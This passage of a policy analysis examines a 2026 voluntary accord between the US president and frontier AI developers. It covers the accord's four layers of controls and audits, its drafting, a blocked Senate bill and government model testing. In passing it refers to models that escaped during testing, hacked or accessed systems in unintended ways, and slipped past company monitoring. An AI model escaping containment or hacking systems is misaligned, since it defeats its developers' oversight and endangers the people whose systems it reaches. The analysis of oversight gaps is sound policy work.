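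Some critics thought the two men were courting investors before their companies went public. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Altman said OpenAI would delay its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Because a delay could cost OpenAI money, this is some evidence that he meant it, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

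Trump rejected a slowdown. He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose." Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus among members while the president remained opposed to regulation. On the morning of the White House lunch where the companies agreed to the Accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might fail to introduce a joint bill before the election.

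### What the companies promised

Trump signed the accord, along with Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up "four layers of controls and audits."

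The first layer is internal controls. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways," an obvious reference to the summer's incidents.

This commitment applies during training as well as after release, which is a strength because a rule that began at release would not have covered the models that escaped during testing. It is also the only one of the four commitments that promises a result in the outside world, and no developer yet knows how to guarantee that result.

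Each company will also "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The value of this commitment depends on how much authority the team has. A company could satisfy the Accord whether or not the team can postpone a launch after discovering, for example, that the company's monitoring software missed a break-in. If the team can only write a memo, the company may be in much the same position as OpenAI when its executives reportedly ignored their staff's warnings.

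The companies will then "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator," who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended." But each company decides what "as intended" means. If a company's policy is to review 1% of its agents' actions, an auditor who confirms that it reviews 1% has done the job, even if 1% is far too little. An evaluator might volunteer an opinion on whether the policy is adequate, but the Accord does not call for one.

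Finally, an independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This could help in a case like OpenAI's, because bad news would reach the directors even if executives preferred to ignore it. It will probably help less at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

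The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law, and committed to taking them whether or not that happens.

### What 308 words leave out

Large public companies already handle their accounts in a similar way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. In accounting, however, the law fills in the details. Companies must publish their audited accounts, a federal oversight board sets standards for the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The Accord has the same structure without any of these rules. It leaves open:

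- which models count as frontier models
- what qualifications and standards an auditor needs, and how often the audits take place
- whether anyone outside the company sees the results
- when the controls have to be in place
- who decides that a company has broken its promise, and what happens then

The accord does not define a frontier model. The signatories could easily have done so by using the threshold of 10^26 computing operations from the withdrawn federal rule and the state laws, or by choosing a better one.

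On enforcement, Trump said that the Accord is "morally binding" and that the companies are "going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have the expertise to spot each other's failures and a commercial reason to point them out, but they can't police audits they never see. All six companies also benefit if the public believes the Accord is working, so they may prefer to keep quiet about a competitor's lapse, especially if they have had a similar one.

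A court or regulator could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception of customers or investors. Deception would be hard to prove here, because a company can argue that its controls were "robust" by its own standards.

### Who wrote it

The idea came from Zuckerberg. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to the state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before the signing. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner and they talked about AI. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped persuade the other guests.

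Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment. The story is fairly reliable because two news organizations each had several sources, but those sources are anonymous and may have had reasons to exaggerate or downplay someone's role.

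The accord's drafting is some of the best evidence of industry influence in any recent AI policy. The head of a company that the pact covers wrote the first draft, and the president signed a version of it about a week later. Donations explain little of this, since Zuckerberg was not a large MAGA Inc. donor and no report gives Brockman, who was, a leading part in the drafting. A seat beside the Speaker at a state dinner seems to have brought more influence over the text than $25 million in donations.

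But Zuckerberg probably did not cause the decision to rely on voluntary promises, since Trump had already publicly rejected new rules. Zuckerberg influenced what the promises contained. An administration draft from before the state dinner would help show how much influence he had, particularly if it included a deadline or a duty to publish.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Neither company's reasons are known. Microsoft is unlikely to object to voluntary safety promises in general, because it has made several.

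### The bill that one senator stopped

While the executives were in Washington, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory version, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He requested unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). Warner has also proposed mandatory reviews by the National Security Agency.

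According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

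Warner told the Senate that he had pared the bill down as far as possible. His cosponsor Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would voluntarily restrain themselves when that could lower their share price. Andy Kim of New Jersey cited the recent incidents.

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he shared the concern about safety but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges." He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while the country was competing with China. He said he was working on a separate bill on catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

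His complaint about haste has some merit, since the bill did not yet have a number and unanimous consent would have left no room for amendments. Warner must have known that someone would probably object, and may have mainly wanted the objection on record. But seven weeks later the Senate passed the permitting act without a hearing, although after much longer negotiations.

The objection about power deserves more weight. The board would see every model before the developer's competitors do, and it would sit inside a department that owns a stake in Intel and licenses Nvidia's exports, so it could help some companies and hurt others. An independent agency or a right to appeal to a judge would reduce that risk. Cruz could have proposed either as an amendment, and neither requires leaving safety to the companies in the meantime.

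Some Republicans supported mandatory rules. Hawley argued in the Washington Post that day for compulsory pre-release testing on national security grounds. Thom Tillis of North Carolina favored starting with rules that the industry thought it could accept, and perhaps some form of certification. Speaker Johnson, outside the White House, promised to "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation.

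### What CAISI tests

The government tests some frontier models through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. CAISI tests for dangerous abilities, mainly in cybersecurity and biological weapons, and depends on agreements with each developer to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic have had such agreements since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to the blog post *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (2026). CAISI cannot keep a model off the market, so the post overstates the center's power when it calls it a "federal gatekeeper."

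Trump's June 2026 order added a second voluntary arrangement, an unpublished framework that PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes as a prerelease review. Officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House in early August. *White House AI safety framework agent accountability*, a post on a personal website, reports a testing period of up to 30 days before release, compared with a maximum of 90 days in the order that Trump declined to sign in May.

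The Accord does not appear to change any of this. None of its four layers mentions CAISI or requires a company to give the government a model, a test result or an audit report. Companies with existing testing agreements keep them, and the Accord does not require Meta or Nvidia to sign one.

A company might try to count CAISI as its "independent external auditor or evaluator." CAISI would fit that role poorly because it examines what a model can do, whereas the Accord's auditor examines whether the company's controls work. A model that is very good at hacking could still be safe to test if the company keeps it contained, while a much weaker model could cause trouble if nobody is watching it. The two checks would complement each other well only if someone could compare their results, which the Accord does not provide for.

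### How it compares with the promises of 2023

All of the six signatories in 2026 except xAI had signed an earlier set of voluntary White House commitments in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to them in July (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

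The 2023 commitments were broader. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and publish reports on their models' capabilities and limits. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and to study risks to society such as bias. The text also defined its scope as models more powerful than GPT-4 and any others then available.

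| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | None | Mandatory |
| Who sets the standards | The companies | The companies, in regular meetings | A board in the Commerce Department |
| Before release | Internal and external testing of the model | Monitoring during training, but no set test | Government access for at least 45 days |
| Outside scrutiny | Experts look for flaws in the model | An auditor checks the company's controls | The board can examine the model |
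| What the government learns | Information on risks that companies choose to share | Nothing required | Reports of incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |

The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by paying more attention to how a company is run. In 2023 the main worry was that a released model might help someone do harm. By 2026 models were acting on their own for long periods inside the companies, so it made sense to ask who was watching them and whether the directors would hear about a failure. But the Accord drops the promises to publish and to inform the government, which had let outsiders judge how well companies kept their other commitments.

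The two administrations also had different plans for what came next. Biden said in July 2023 that he would issue an executive order and pursue legislation. The order led to a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed and later withdrew. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes the 2023 commitments as a transitional measure. Trump presented the Accord as almost a constitution for the industry. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

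### Speed, expertise and the case for a law

The Accord's main merit is that it was reached at all. Zuckerberg and the others produced it in about a week, while the Senate's bipartisan talks were making no progress. Musk, Amodei and Brockman all signed it, although they disagree about a great deal. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step toward a self-regulatory standard, but one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

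Supporters can also point to companies' expertise. The engineers who run a company's monitoring know far more about it than a congressional committee does, and they can change a standard within days when a new kind of failure appears, while a statute may take years to amend. This is a good argument for letting companies help write technical standards, as they do in aviation and banking, but a weaker one for letting them decide whether to follow those standards.

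The Accord could also be the basis for a later law. Six companies have said in writing that independent audits and board oversight are reasonable, which would make it awkward for them to oppose a bill requiring both. The electricity pledge became law in much the same way. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was not the only thing the industry would ever do, and Amodei called it "a start."

David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the Accord "is no substitute for hard law" because it leaves the companies a lot of freedom. He pointed out that the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks." An auditor who visits once a year would miss several models, and the Accord does not require even an annual visit. Robinson's view carries more weight than that of most critics because he had seen how a frontier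 company makes these decisions, but he is not a neutral witness, having just quit.

Competition strengthens the case for a law. Suppose two companies each find a flaw that would take two months to fix. If one waits and the other releases, the one that waits loses customers and investors. Amodei and Altman may both want to go slower and still be unable to do it alone. A law that required both companies to wait would remove this disadvantage. The Accord does not remove it, because none of its four layers sets a point at which a company must stop training or hold back a model.

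OpenAI had lobbied for laws that were stronger than the promises it made in the Accord. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the federal framework that the company proposed in June, which would have written recent and pending state laws into federal law. In September, the company also asked Congress for mandatory evaluations before release. These requests suggest that the industry would have tolerated stronger terms than the Accord's modest ones.

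Public trust is another weakness. A Quinnipiac poll found that 74% of Americans lack trust in AI executives (Basu, 2026, *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*). When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust these executives to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Publishing the audits would give the public a better reason to trust them.

Whether the Accord does more good than harm probably depends on its effect on Congress. It will have been a useful first draft if the companies carry it out and Congress later adds deadlines, publication requirements and penalties. But it could leave the public less safe than no pact at all if members treat it as a reason to wait, and there are already signs of this. Johnson discussed the industry's principles when reporters asked him about legislation, and David Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility"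 for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

### What has happened since the signing

More details were supposed to follow the lunch. On October 10 the Associated Press reported that the administration had yet to explain how the companies would prevent what Altman called "bad things". Neither the White House nor the signatories appear to have published common standards, a list of auditors or an audit since then. Some of this work may be going on in private. Two months is also a short time to hire an auditor when nobody has defined the job, though a company could have named its board committee much sooner.

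The Accord relies on employees to report problems to an internal team, but unlike California's law, its four layers include no protection for whistleblowers. About a week after the signing, three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work." OpenAI may have had other grounds for dismissing them, but employees are less likely to report problems if they think they could be fired for it.

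Warner promised to keep pushing his bill, but the Senate had recessed until after the midterms. Schatz had suggested taking up AI safety in the session between the election and the new year. By early December, Congress had passed the permitting act in that session but no law on testing frontier models. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee when Democrats take over in January 2027. Any senator, including Cruz, will still be able to block a request for unanimous consent, so Warner's bill would need floor time, 60 votes to end a filibuster and, probably, Trump's signature.

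In early December several of the companies also agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible AI development that followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the framework over about two months, so this time the first draft did not come from one of the companies.
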